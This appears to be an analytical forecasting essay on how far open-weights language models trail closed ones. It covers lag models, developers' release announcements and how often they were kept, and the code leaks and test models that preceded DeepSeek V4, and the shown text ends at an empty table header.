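Dividing by the leader's speed turns this into a lag in months, (1 − a/ν)/δ. If a follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's speed and it closes 13% of the gap each month by copying, it settles about six months behind. Better copying would shorten the lag but not end it. To draw level and stay there, the follower's own research would have to be at least as fast as the leader's, which is a much stronger condition than one would infer from the trend line.

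In this model, the gap reopens when the leader jumps ahead. With a 13% monthly rate, about half of the extra gap closes within five months. This fits the cycle of jumps and catch-ups in the ECI record. But the numbers are illustrative, because Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and worked out what they implied about copying.

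The 12 months refer to a leader that stops. If it halts with a gap of G₀, the follower needs

T* = ln(1 + δ × G₀ / a) / δ

to catch up, which is twice the original six-month lag in Gan's example. The follower slows down as it approaches because a leader that stands still provides less and less to copy. Adding a typical lag therefore assumes that closed developers keep moving. If they all paused after Fable 5.2, a six-month follower would match it in November 2027 instead of May.

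*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes conditions under which the gap does close. Developers must improve by at least some fixed fraction of their gap each period, and investment must bring diminishing returns, so that everyone's progress eventually slows. In Gan's terms, ν and a both shrink towards zero, and so does the settled gap.

The evidence comes from LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. When a developer released a new model, it tended to improve more in categories where the gap was larger, by 4.8 extra points for every extra 10 points of gap. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The tenth-ranked model can be closed, though, so these figures show that the field became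 more crowded but are weak evidence about open weights. The assumption of slowing progress has not held on the ECI either. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, more than twice the rate of models without reasoning training.

A third argument is that the measure itself can close the gap. In Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a "meek" model has a constant training budget, while spending on the frontier model keeps growing. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Suppose the effective computation behind the cheap model grows by a factor m each year and behind the expensive one by a larger factor f, from the same start C. A performance measure P favours cheap models in the long run if

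P(fᵗ × C) − P(mᵗ × C) → 0 as t grows

Fogelson and colleagues prove that this holds for every measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, provided that more computation never lowers the score, because both models approach the limit and the difference between them vanishes. For well-behaved measures without a limit, it holds only if the measure grows more slowly than log log of the computation, which is extremely slow. Time horizons grow much faster than that, and so does the ECI if, as the paper suggests, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation.

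The same two models can be close on one kind of measure and far apart on the other. A closed model that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step job 61% of the time if it has no chance to correct mistakes. An open model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the same job 36% of the time.

It would be wrong to conclude from this theorem that the lag in months must shrink. The cheap model reaches a given level when its computation reaches the same amount, whatever the test, so

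lag = t × (ln f / ln m − 1)

where t is the year in which the expensive model got there. With growth of 10 times a year for the expensive model and 4 times for the cheap one, the lag is eight months for a level reached in year one and two years for a level reached in year three. It keeps growing even while the percentage scores converge. Open developers do raise their budgets, so their real position is better than this. But a narrowing score gap on an ageing test is compatible with a growing lag.

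| Account | Lag in months | Score gap on a test with a ceiling | Score gap on a scale without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling trend line | Falls to zero | Closes | Closes |
| Settled gap (Gan) | Levels off | Closes near the ceiling | Levels off |
| Fixed budget against growing budget (Fogelson and colleagues) | Grows | Closes | Usually stays or grows |

Percentage tests can't separate these accounts, because all three predict the same thing near the ceiling. Separating them requires a scale without a ceiling, tracked through several closed-model jumps. The ECI is the best candidate so far. Interconnects put open models' lag on it at roughly three to seven months ever since DeepSeek's R1. The average score gap was 7 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 study and 8 in early 2026, and Mozilla gives 5 for 1 September 2026. These figures look most like a settled gap with cycles around it. Mozilla's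 doubling times favour a closing gap. If they hold, open models will match closed ones on task length in summer 2027, which would be hard to mistake for a cycle.

A pause by closed developers would provide a separate test of Gan's account of copying. It would support the account if open models then took much longer than usual to match the last closed release. If they matched it on schedule, they must have been relying less on the leader than Gan assumes.

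### Lambert's bets

Lambert expects the closed companies to pull away, mainly for economic reasons. He set out his expectations in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), where he admitted surprise that closed models had not already extended their lead, given how much more computing power their developers have. His main bets are these:

- American closed developers will clearly draw ahead, although open developers will keep pace on well-established benchmarks.
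- Chinese open-weights companies will run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026. The effect on their models' capabilities will show three to nine months later.
- Closed models will dominate work in which one person keeps bringing new problems, such as direct assistance to office workers. Open models will gain share in repetitive automated tasks.
- The US will slowly regain ground in the adoption of open models from early 2027.
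- Restrictions on distillation will not decide the balance of capabilities.

The first bet depends on feedback from customers. Developers increasingly train models on the work people do with coding agents, and the companies with the most paying users see the most of that work. In Gan's equation, this would raise the leader's speed ν and perhaps lower δ, since a follower can't copy customer data from a published model. Both changes widen the settled gap.

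By early December, nothing had confirmed Lambert's first bet. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release was the shortest in Raschka's list. But the bet was not due in 2026. If funding problems began in December, Lambert's interval would put the first visible effect between March and September 2027. American companies have published more open weights since he wrote, including Ergo, but his bet on the US is about how many people use such models, which takes longer to change.

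"Clearly draw ahead" also needs a numerical threshold before anyone can score it. A reasonable test would be whether the standing lag on the ECI stays above seven months, the top of its range since R1.

### The further wait for a consumer graphics card

An open model that matches a closed one may still be too large to run on a home computer. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as fit on the best gaming card. The blogger solresol describes a cascade in which an ability appears first in leading general models, then in open-weights models, then in cheap or free models, then on local graphics cards, and finally on ordinary office machines.

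Epoch AI measured the wait for the graphics card in August 2025. It found that the best models able to run on one gaming card matched the overall frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. To decide which models fit, Epoch added up the memory for the weights, the memory for the text being processed and about 2 gibibytes of overhead. With weights compressed to about half a byte per parameter, the limit was 40 billion parameters, up from 28 billion on the previous card. Epoch then fitted one line to the best small models and another to the frontier, and took the average distance between them:

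| Measure | Average lag of models on one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

These lags are counted from the closed model's release, so they already include the wait for larger open models. Open-weights models typically trailed by three to four months in that period, so the extra wait for the card was somewhere between two and nine months.

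Epoch warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag longer. The calculation also allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models could already average 20,000 tokens per answer. That would raise the memory needed for text from 6.6 to about 15 gibibytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters. Agents working on long tasks may need even more memory.

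A later forecast is much less optimistic. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months, in late 2027. He called this estimate conservative. He was referring to a new, more efficient model, since GLM-5.2 itself would not fit on the card. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag between GPT-5.4's release and an equally capable model on a gaming card would therefore be around 20 months, compared with the 6 to 12 months that Epoch measured.

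The two estimates differ on when a Fable 5.2-class model will run on a gaming card. Epoch's range gives May to November 2027. Adding Osman's 18 months to an open-weights match in March 2027 gives September 2028. The later date is safer for long agent tasks, because Epoch tested models mostly on short questions and assumed short texts when it set its memory limit.

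## Reading announcements of larger models still to come

Forecasters can use a typical lag to estimate a date for open-weights models as a group. To predict when one company will publish its next large model, they can often start from what the company has announced. The table below tracks eight announcements from April 2024 to July 2026. In six cases, a model became available to download 11 to 209 days later. In the other two, none had become available about a year or more after the announcement.

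| Developer and date | Wording | Promised time | Weights published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 18 April 2024 | Models of over 400 billion parameters "still training" | "Over the coming months" | 23 July 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 96 |
| DeepSeek, 20 November 2024 | "Open-source models & API" | "Coming soon" | 20 January 2025 (R1) | 61 |
| Alibaba, 24 February 2025 | Open-source launch of QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max | "Planned soon" | Not by 12 August 2026 | More than 530 |
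| OpenAI, 31 March 2025 | "Our first open language model since GPT-2" | "In the coming months" | 5 August 2025 (gpt-oss) | 127 |
| Meta, 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth "still training" | None | Not by April 2026 | More than 360 |
| Mistral, 7 May 2025 | "Something 'large'" | "Over the next few weeks" | 2 December 2025 (Mistral Large 3) | 209 |
| Moonshot, 16 July 2026 | Full weights of Kimi K3 | "By July 27, 2026" | 26 or 27 July 2026 | 11 |
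| Alibaba, 19 July 2026 | Open weights of Qwen 3.8 | "Soon" | 12 August 2026 | 24 |

Each count runs from the first public statement to the day the weights were released. Both dates should come from the developer's own pages where possible, because other writers often treat separate stages of a release as one. The investor Tunguz (2026), for example, wrote that Moonshot "shipped" K3 as an open-weights model on 16 July, before the weights were out. He also expected DeepSeek's V4 to leave preview in mid-July, about a month before it did.

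### The six models that arrived

Meta (2024) gave the most detailed notice. When it released Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it wrote that its largest models had over 400 billion and were still training. It showed benchmark scores from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. It also promised a research paper once training was over, and versions that could handle images, more languages and longer texts.

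Most of this arrived together 96 days later. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) announced the 405-billion-parameter model along with new 8B and 70B versions, support for eight languages and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Meta had trained the April models on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The research paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has the same date, but Meta had still not released the versions that handle images.

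The name had also changed, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Willison wrote in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that people had waited months for the largest Llama 3 model and were getting a whole new family instead. A forecasting question that required the name "Llama 3" could have ended in a dispute like the one over V4.

DeepSeek also delivered something different from what it had shown. In November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site and announced that open models were coming soon. Two months later DeepSeek (2025) published R1 under the MIT licence, with six smaller models distilled from it. R1-Lite-Preview had fewer parameters than R1, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, and DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it published 36 days after the announcement. DeepSeek would have failed under a rule that required the weights of the previewed model, though most users would rather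 have had R1.

Nearly half of R1's lag behind OpenAI's o1-preview built up during the wait between R1-Lite-Preview and R1. DeepSeek reported that R1-Lite-Preview performed at o1-preview's level on two mathematics benchmarks when o1-preview was 69 days old. By the time anyone could download R1, o1-preview was 130 days old.

OpenAI twice changed its schedule for releasing an open-weights model. In *Open model feedback*, a form for developers, it said the release would come "in the coming months". The form is undated, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) reported the plan on 31 March 2025 and described the model as still under development. Chief executive Sam Altman said the same day that the company still had "some decisions to make", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*.

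On 10 June Altman moved the release to "later this summer but not June", according to *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (Tom's Guide, 2025). He said the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. A month later, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reported on 12 July that OpenAI wanted more safety tests and had no new date.

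The indefinite delay lasted 24 days. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models on 5 August, later in the summer, as Altman had said in June. He had originally compared the planned model's reasoning with o3-mini's, and OpenAI reported that the larger model performed close to the newer o4-mini on core reasoning tests. The delay may therefore have produced a better model.

Developers are more likely to postpone a release late for safety tests when the weights are open, because nobody can recall them afterwards. As Aidan Clark of OpenAI put it, "this one can't be deprecated". A model that looks finished may therefore still be weeks from release.

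Mistral's hint was the least precise of the eight. Willison (2025) found it at the bottom of the Mistral Medium 3 announcement, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3* (2025) dates to 7 May. The company wrote that it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks and was excited to "open" up what came next. Mistral itself put both words in quotation marks, which readers took as a pun on Mistral Large and open weights.

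Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, almost 30 weeks after the hint in May. Even if "a few weeks" means six, the model was 167 days late. It may also have been a different model from the one Mistral hinted at, since Mistral didn't name that one. If Mistral dropped its first attempt and trained another, the hint should count as a failure.

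In May, Mistral claimed that even its medium-sized model was far better than leading open models such as Llama 4 Maverick. Other open models improved before its larger model arrived, and in December Mistral reported that Large 3 ranked sixth among open models on LM Arena.

The two shortest waits are from July 2026. Moonshot named a date for K3's weights and met it. Alibaba gave much less information when it announced Qwen 3.8. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the preview had no benchmark scores, model card or licence terms, although Alibaba ranked the model "second only to Fable 5". On 3 August Alibaba (2026) officially launched the model and scheduled the weights for the following week. Its Qwen team uploaded them on 12 August, within the scheduled week, according to the team's release log.

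But it did not publish everything it had shown. In July SiliconANGLE described the preview as the first Qwen model with more than a trillion parameters that could process images and video. The Qwen model card lists vision input as an extra feature of the paid version, along with built-in tools and a mode that answers without extended reasoning. A company that had planned to read scanned documents on its own servers would have received the weights on time but been unable to use them for that.

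### The two that did not

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one called Behemoth. Meta wrote that Behemoth was still training and already beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Apart from the size of the model, the situation looked much like April 2024, when Meta released two smaller models and showed early scores for a third that was still training. That third model, Llama 3.1, came out 96 days after its preview. A forecaster who assumed the same gap would have expected Behemoth on 10 July 2025.

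Meta delayed the release of Behemoth first to June and then to "fall or later", according to Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. That summer, Analytics India Magazine reported that teams had stopped running tests on Behemoth after Meta announced its superintelligence lab. Engineers had also worried that the model would not perform as well as Meta had publicly said.

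Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, wrote that Meta aborted Behemoth because it performed poorly. That explanation comes from press reports and commentators, not from Meta. The outcome is less doubtful. Codersera's *Why Llama 4 is a disaster*, a company blog post, noted that by April 2026 Meta had neither released the model nor given a public timeline. By then Meta had also turned towards closed models.

Readers could have noticed at the time that the two announcements were worded differently. In 2024 Meta wrote "we'll release multiple models". In 2025 Meta offered in its summary to "share more details" about Behemoth, and Willison quotes Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, using the same words. Neither 2025 statement mentioned publishing the weights. One pair of announcements can't prove that such wording matters, but it is easy to check whether a developer has promised a download or only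 described a model.

Alibaba's broken promise to open-source two models got far less attention. In February 2025, Qwen introduced QwQ-Max-Preview, a reasoning model that people could try on Qwen's chat site. The preview model wrote the announcement, which said an open-source launch of QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max was "planned soon". TestingCatalog's *Alibaba unveils QwQ-Max-Preview with advanced reasoning* (2025) reproduces the team's post of 24 February and presents the plan as confirmed.

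The announcement also promised smaller reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, which was available under an Apache 2.0 licence by 5 March (Willison, *QwQ-32B*). Alibaba apparently never released the two large models openly. In August 2026 Qwen described 3.8 as its first open release of a Max-class model, which would be wrong if either of them had come out. The table counts the two together because Alibaba promised them in one sentence. Counting them separately would make the record six out of nine.

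### What separated kept promises from broken ones

The best predictor of the wait was **whether the model already worked**. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba (for Qwen 3.8) each had at least a preview version when they promised a release. Moonshot delivered in 11 days, DeepSeek in 61 and Alibaba in 24. Meta and OpenAI were still developing their models, and took 96 and 127 days. Mistral, which described its model as work in progress, took 209. The difference makes sense because a developer with an unfinished model still has to complete the training, adapt the model to follow instructions and test it.

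This evidence is weak, though. If the six waits were unrelated to the state of the model, the three shortest would still all fall in the first group one time in 20. The groups were also chosen after the results were known. And a working model did not guarantee a release, since people could already use QwQ-Max-Preview when Alibaba promised the weights, which it then did not release. Knowing whether a model works is more useful for predicting when its weights will be released than whether they will be.

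**A date** helped when it was close and specific. Moonshot met its deadline, and so did Alibaba once it had said "next week". OpenAI missed a launch that was a week away. Vaguer phrases were poor guides:

| Phrase | Days until the weights |
|---|---|
| "Soon" | 24, 61, or more than 530 without a release |
| "The next few weeks" | 209 |
| "The coming months" | 96 and 127 |

The longest wait that ended in a release followed a promise of "weeks", and the waits after both promises of "months" were shorter. A promise of "weeks" is therefore not, on its own, a reason to expect an earlier release than a promise of "months". A specific date also partly reflects how finished the model is, because a company can name a day more safely when little work remains.

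Promises to publish older models need deadlines too, although training can no longer delay their release. In early August 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X that the company would open-source Grok 2 the following week. xAI released the weights on 23 August, about a week late. Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which put its deadline near the end of February 2026.

When Nvidia published the small Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, it said that the larger Super and Ultra would be available in the first half of 2026. A forecaster should enter the two models separately, each with a deadline of 30 June, because one could arrive on time without the other. The table of eight leaves out the Grok and Nemotron promises.

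**Benchmark scores** did not help predict whether an announced model would be released. Meta showed early scores for both Llama 3.1 405B and Behemoth, but released only the first. OpenAI and Mistral gave no scores in their first statements, and both released their models. Early scores show that some version of the model exists. They may also make release harder, because outsiders can test the weights and compare the results with the company's claims.

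Meta had just advertised a score of 1417 on LM Arena for an experimental chat version of Maverick, and according to Codersera that version briefly ranked second. The version that people could download ranked about 32nd. If Behemoth also fell short of its published scores, as the engineers reportedly feared, releasing it would have exposed a similar gap. That is a plausible reason for holding it back, but Meta has not confirmed it.

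**Smaller models from the same family** were no better as a sign that an announced larger model would be released. Meta published two smaller Llama models ahead of each of two larger ones, but released only one of the larger ones. Alibaba published QwQ-32B but did not release QwQ-Max. OpenAI released gpt-oss without first publishing a smaller open model from the same family.

A small release can remove part of the reason to release the large model. Meta attributed the quality of Scout and Maverick to distillation from Behemoth, so by the time it previewed Behemoth, it had already benefited from the model without publishing it. Llama 3.1 405B was also meant to help improve smaller models, but Meta treated that as a reason to publish it and changed its licence so that developers could use the model's outputs to train their own.

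The developer's actions during the wait may be more informative than the first announcement. Altman postponed gpt-oss in public and gave a reason each time. Alibaba first said "soon" and, 15 days later, "next week". Meta gave no public date for Behemoth, and most of the news about it came from unnamed employees. A public postponement delays the expected date but shows that the company still intends to publish. This comparison rests on very few cases, and Mistral delivered after missing its own timing by months, so silence alone should not count as a cancellation. A report that staff have stopped testing the model is much stronger evidence of one, and unintended traces in public code can add to it.

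### Keeping undelivered models in the count

Looking up announcement dates from a list of released models leaves out models that were announced but not released, such as QwQ-Max. The six models that were released took an average of 88 days to arrive after being announced. Including the two unreleased models, with their waits counted up to the last date they were known to be unreleased, raises the average to about 178 days, and it will rise further unless both come out.

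The share delivered by a given day is easier to use than an average, because it doesn't require a final waiting time for every model:

| Time since the announcement | Delivered, counting only models that arrived | Delivered, counting all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 90 days | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 180 days | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| 300 days | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

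For someone who needs the model within six months, the first column therefore gives a 83% chance and the second gives 63%. The second is the right starting point on the day of an announcement, when nobody knows which group the model will join. Even 63% is probably too high, because these eight cases are well known, and people remember a promised model better when a release followed.

Recent promises raise the same problem as the unfinished waits for an open-weights match. Suppose a company promised a model 40 days ago and has not published it yet. The standard way to count such a case is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It multiplies together the share of promises that stay open at each delivery:

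share still waiting after t days = product of (1 − deliveries on a day ÷ promises still under observation just before it), over all delivery days up to t

With the new promise added, nine are under observation when K3 arrives on day 11, and eight when Qwen 3.8 arrives on day 24. The new promise then drops out at day 40, because nothing is known about it beyond that point. Six remain when R1 arrives on day 61. The share still waiting at 90 days is

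8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 = 0.65

so about 35% have arrived. Counting the new promise as a failure would have given 33%, and leaving it out 38%. With one recent promise the difference is small, but it grows when a list contains many.

The method assumes that a promise that drops out of the count is as likely to be kept as others still open at the same age. This is reasonable for a promise that drops out because it is recent, but not for a model that its developer has cancelled. A cancelled model should stay in the count as permanently undelivered, because if the forecaster removed it on the day of the cancellation, the calculation would treat it as if it might still arrive at the usual rate.

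A promised model also becomes less likely to arrive the longer it stays unreleased. Developers eventually released six of the eight models, but only two of the four still unreleased after 100 days and one of the three still unreleased after 130 days. A forecaster who gave Behemoth a 75% chance of release in April 2025 should therefore have lowered it by autumn, even without reading the press reports.

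## Hints in release notes, public code and anonymous test models

DeepSeek gave no public launch date for V4, but by early March 2026 outsiders had compiled a long list of its expected features and the press had named several launch dates. These claims came from remarks in release notes, research papers, code for an unreleased model, changes to DeepSeek's website and unnamed sources. Most of the technical details turned out to be right or nearly right, though every launch date published before April was wrong.

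Hints like these don't commit a developer to anything. Some appear because a new model needs software before anyone can run it, and others because the developer wants feedback or an employee talks about the model. They can still help a forecaster, but most are better evidence of what a company is building than of when it will release it.

### Wording in release notes

On 29 September 2025 DeepSeek published V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that it called "an intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture". The model introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or word fragment) to the tokens before it, and it requires a lot of computation in long texts. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move*, the sparse version uses a small indexer to pick the 2,048 most relevant tokens and ignores the rest.

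The note was a good guide to V4's design. In many of its layers, V4 compresses the text and then applies the same sparse attention to it, according to DeepSeek's technical report. But V4 came 207 days after the note, and DeepSeek's next general-purpose model was V3.2, released on 1 December, so "intermediate step" did not mean that the next release would be the new generation.

The benchmark scores in the note were little help in predicting V4's capabilities. DeepSeek had trained V3.2-Exp the same way as its predecessor to isolate the effect of the new attention, and both models scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro. A reader could easily have mistaken the equal scores for stalled progress.

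The label "experimental" was more useful for timing, since the regular V3.2 came 63 days after V3.2-Exp. A final version usually follows a "preview" release too. R1 came 61 days after R1-Lite-Preview, and V4-Pro's general release came 111 days after its preview. The Chinese company Tencent launched Hy3 Preview in late April 2026 and the final Hy3 about ten weeks later, in early July. QwQ-Max-Preview is the exception, because Alibaba never published the final model's weights.

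A final version can differ a good deal from its preview. Tencent collected feedback from more than 50 products and did more training before it released Hy3, according to the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. SemiAnalysis notes that the model page for V4-Pro's August weights lists 1.7 trillion parameters, up from 1.6 trillion in the preview.

Version numbers help only once the developer has used them. After V3.1, DeepSeek's small steps to V3.2-Exp and V3.2 correctly suggested that it was still improving the same generation. Rumoured numbers are less reliable. According to Kilo Code's *DeepSeek V4*, people were waiting for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in February 2026, but the model turned out to be Sonnet 4.6.

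DeepSeek gave an unusual hint when it released V3.1 on 21 August 2025. It wrote that the model used "UE8M0 FP8" and added in a comment that the format was meant for the coming generation of Chinese chips. FP8 stores each number in eight bits. Each block of numbers shares a scale so that the model can cover a wider range of values, and UE8M0 is a format for that scale. All eight of its bits hold the exponent, so it can express only powers of two.

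More than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose overnight after a one-sentence comment from DeepSeek about new chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. Trivium China, in *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025), judged that the markets had apparently misunderstood the comment. It did correctly hint at DeepSeek's direction, since V4 launched with "full support" from Huawei's chips, as Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. The launch came eight months after the comment, though Fortune (2025) had quoted DeepSeek as calling the new chips "soon-to-be-released".

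Readers could also easily mistake the comment for news about training. A chip that can run a finished model may not be suitable for training one. Recode China AI cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after repeated failures. In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

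### Code for models that are not out yet

Weights can't run without code that combines them in the right way. If a model's design is new, someone has to write that code for each program people use, such as Transformers (Hugging Face's software library), vLLM (for servers) or llama.cpp (for personal computers). These programs are developed in public, so a developer who wants a model to work in all of them on launch day has to reveal part of its design beforehand.

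Code for Qwen3 appeared in public libraries before Alibaba released the model. Hugging Face's *Qwen3* says the code entered Transformers on 31 March 2025, 29 days before the model's release on 29 April. Willison (2025), in *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, found that by launch day llama.cpp had supported the design for three weeks and the first code for Apple computers was more than a month old. Together, these traces correctly indicated that a new Qwen generation was close.

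The code was a less reliable guide to which models would appear. Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* documentation page had the placeholder "To be released with the official model launch" in place of a description. Further down, it listed Qwen3-MoE-15B-A2B, a model with 15 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active at a time. None of the eight models Alibaba released on 29 April had that size.

The default settings on the same page explain the name. Each expert, one of the many small networks in a mixture of experts, consists of three tables of numbers, so

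parameters in the experts = layers × experts per layer × 3 × hidden size × expert width

The listed defaults give 24 × 128 × 3 × 2,048 × 768, or 14.5 billion parameters. The rest of the model adds about a billion, for a total of roughly 15 billion. With 48 layers instead of 24, the same calculation gives about 30 billion, the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba did release. A forecaster who had read the code would have predicted the right design but half the actual size.

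The warning before Qwen3.5 was shorter. An unverified page, *Qwen3.5 Architecture Analysis* (2026), describes a request by a Qwen team member to add the model to Transformers. The request was still open on 8 February 2026. It covered models that could process images and that replaced most of their standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that needs less computation. Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 model on 15 February, and it had both features, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

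Some models leave no such trace because they reuse an old design. Programs that could run DeepSeek's V3, for example, could also run R1. Raschka says that Qwen3-Coder-Next, from early February 2026, has exactly the same architecture as the earlier Qwen3-Next. Developers also differ in how much they prepare for a release. Willison had not seen any other company put in as much effort as Alibaba did for Qwen3. Most published the weights for one kind of hardware and left the rest to volunteers. A lack of new code is therefore weak evidence that no release is coming.

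Finished repositories give the shortest warning of a release. Around 1 August 2025, pages for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were briefly visible on Hugging Face. OpenAI had postponed the release indefinitely three weeks earlier, so the pages were a strong sign that the delay was nearly over, and the models came out on 5 August. But a release can be close even when no page is visible. Nobody could find a repository for Kimi K3 when Moonshot launched it, yet the weights arrived within eleven days.

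### Anonymous test models and silent updates

Some developers test a model in public under an invented name. On OpenRouter, such a model is usually free to use, and the developer sees how it performs on real work. On LM Arena, voters don't know which models wrote the answers. Anonymity lets the developer measure reactions without its own name influencing them, and withdraw a weak model without embarrassment.

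Anonymous tests tend to come late in development, when the model already works. A model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026 and turned out to be an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5. Raschka dates its release to 12 February, so the test gave six days' notice.

The main difficulty with anonymous test models is working out who made them. On 11 March 2026, an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with a context window of a million tokens. People had been waiting weeks for DeepSeek's V4, and many users suspected this was it. A week later Xiaomi identified it as an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The way a model splits unusual text into tokens is better evidence of who built it than its own answer to that question, because models pick up names from text that other models wrote. V4 kept V3's vocabulary except for a few special tokens, so a careful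 tester could probably have distinguished it from a rival's model.

Even correctly identifying the developer of an anonymous test model doesn't show that its weights will be published. In early April 2025, days after OpenAI announced its plan for an open-weights model, an anonymous model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. It was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is closed.

Developers also change their own services without announcing it. Around 9 March 2026, users noticed that DeepSeek's website could handle much longer texts. According to Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek V4 Is the AI Industry's Biggest Tease*, people called the new model "V4 Lite" and said it had about 200 billion parameters and a million-token context window. Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepSeek V4 Delays Continue, Engram Architecture Paper Reveals What's Being Built* also reported the longer context, but DeepSeek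 never confirmed the change. The details are uncertain because both are minor sites relying on what users told each other.

If the update was a test of V4, it was a better guide to the model than to its release date. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and a million-token window, which is close to the rumour, but DeepSeek released it 46 days later. A better sign of an imminent launch came in early April, when DeepSeek's website began to offer a "quick mode" and an "expert mode". Within about three weeks, the company released V4 as a small, fast model and a large one.

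### The signals before DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's V4 is the best test case because there was nearly every kind of hint about it. Recode China AI notes that reports had predicted the release of both V4 and R2 in the first half of 2025. It describes two explanations for the delay, either that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the results or that the Huawei training runs had failed. DeepSeek has confirmed neither.

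The signals became frequent in January 2026. On 9 January the technology news site The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek would launch V4 in mid-February. CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) added that DeepSeek's internal tests suggested the model might beat Claude and GPT at coding. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

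Two research papers appeared around the same time. One described manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. Most language models pass information from layer to layer by adding each layer's output to its input:

output = x + F(x)

Hyper-connections carry several copies of x (four in V4) and mix them at every layer. The mixing makes the model more flexible, but over many layers it can make the values grow out of control. mHC prevents this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of the mixing table to add up to one, so that mixing redistributes the signal among the copies without amplifying it.

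The other paper, written with Peking University, introduced Engram, a large table in which the model looks up fixed knowledge. For example, a standard model has to work out each time that "New", "York" and "City" belong together, while a model with Engram can retrieve the phrase from the table. The table can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip.

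Then developers found an unknown name, "MODEL1", in the public code for FlashMLA, DeepSeek's software for speeding up attention on Nvidia chips. TechNode (2026) reported on 21 January that the name appeared next to "V32", the label for V3.2, and that the two models stored and processed text differently. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, counted 28 mentions of MODEL1 across 114 files.

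According to PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update*, MODEL1 used 576 bytes for each block of stored attention data, compared with 656 for V3.2, fixed the size of an attention head at 512, and had room for a second store. V4's attention heads are also size 512, and the model combines compressed text with an uncompressed copy of the latest 128 tokens, which may be what the second store was for. vLLM's code documentation shows that it runs V4 with FlashMLA. DeepSeek has not confirmed that MODEL1 was V4, but the close match makes any other explanation unlikely.

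In February, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' early access to V4 but left out Nvidia and AMD, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia*. V4 had been expected around Lunar New Year, which by then was passing without a release. On 2 March, TechNode relayed a Financial Times report that V4 would come out that week and generate text, images and video.

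DeepSeek released it on 24 April. The next table compares what the signals suggested with what arrived.

| Feature | Where it came from | V4 at launch |
|---|---|---|
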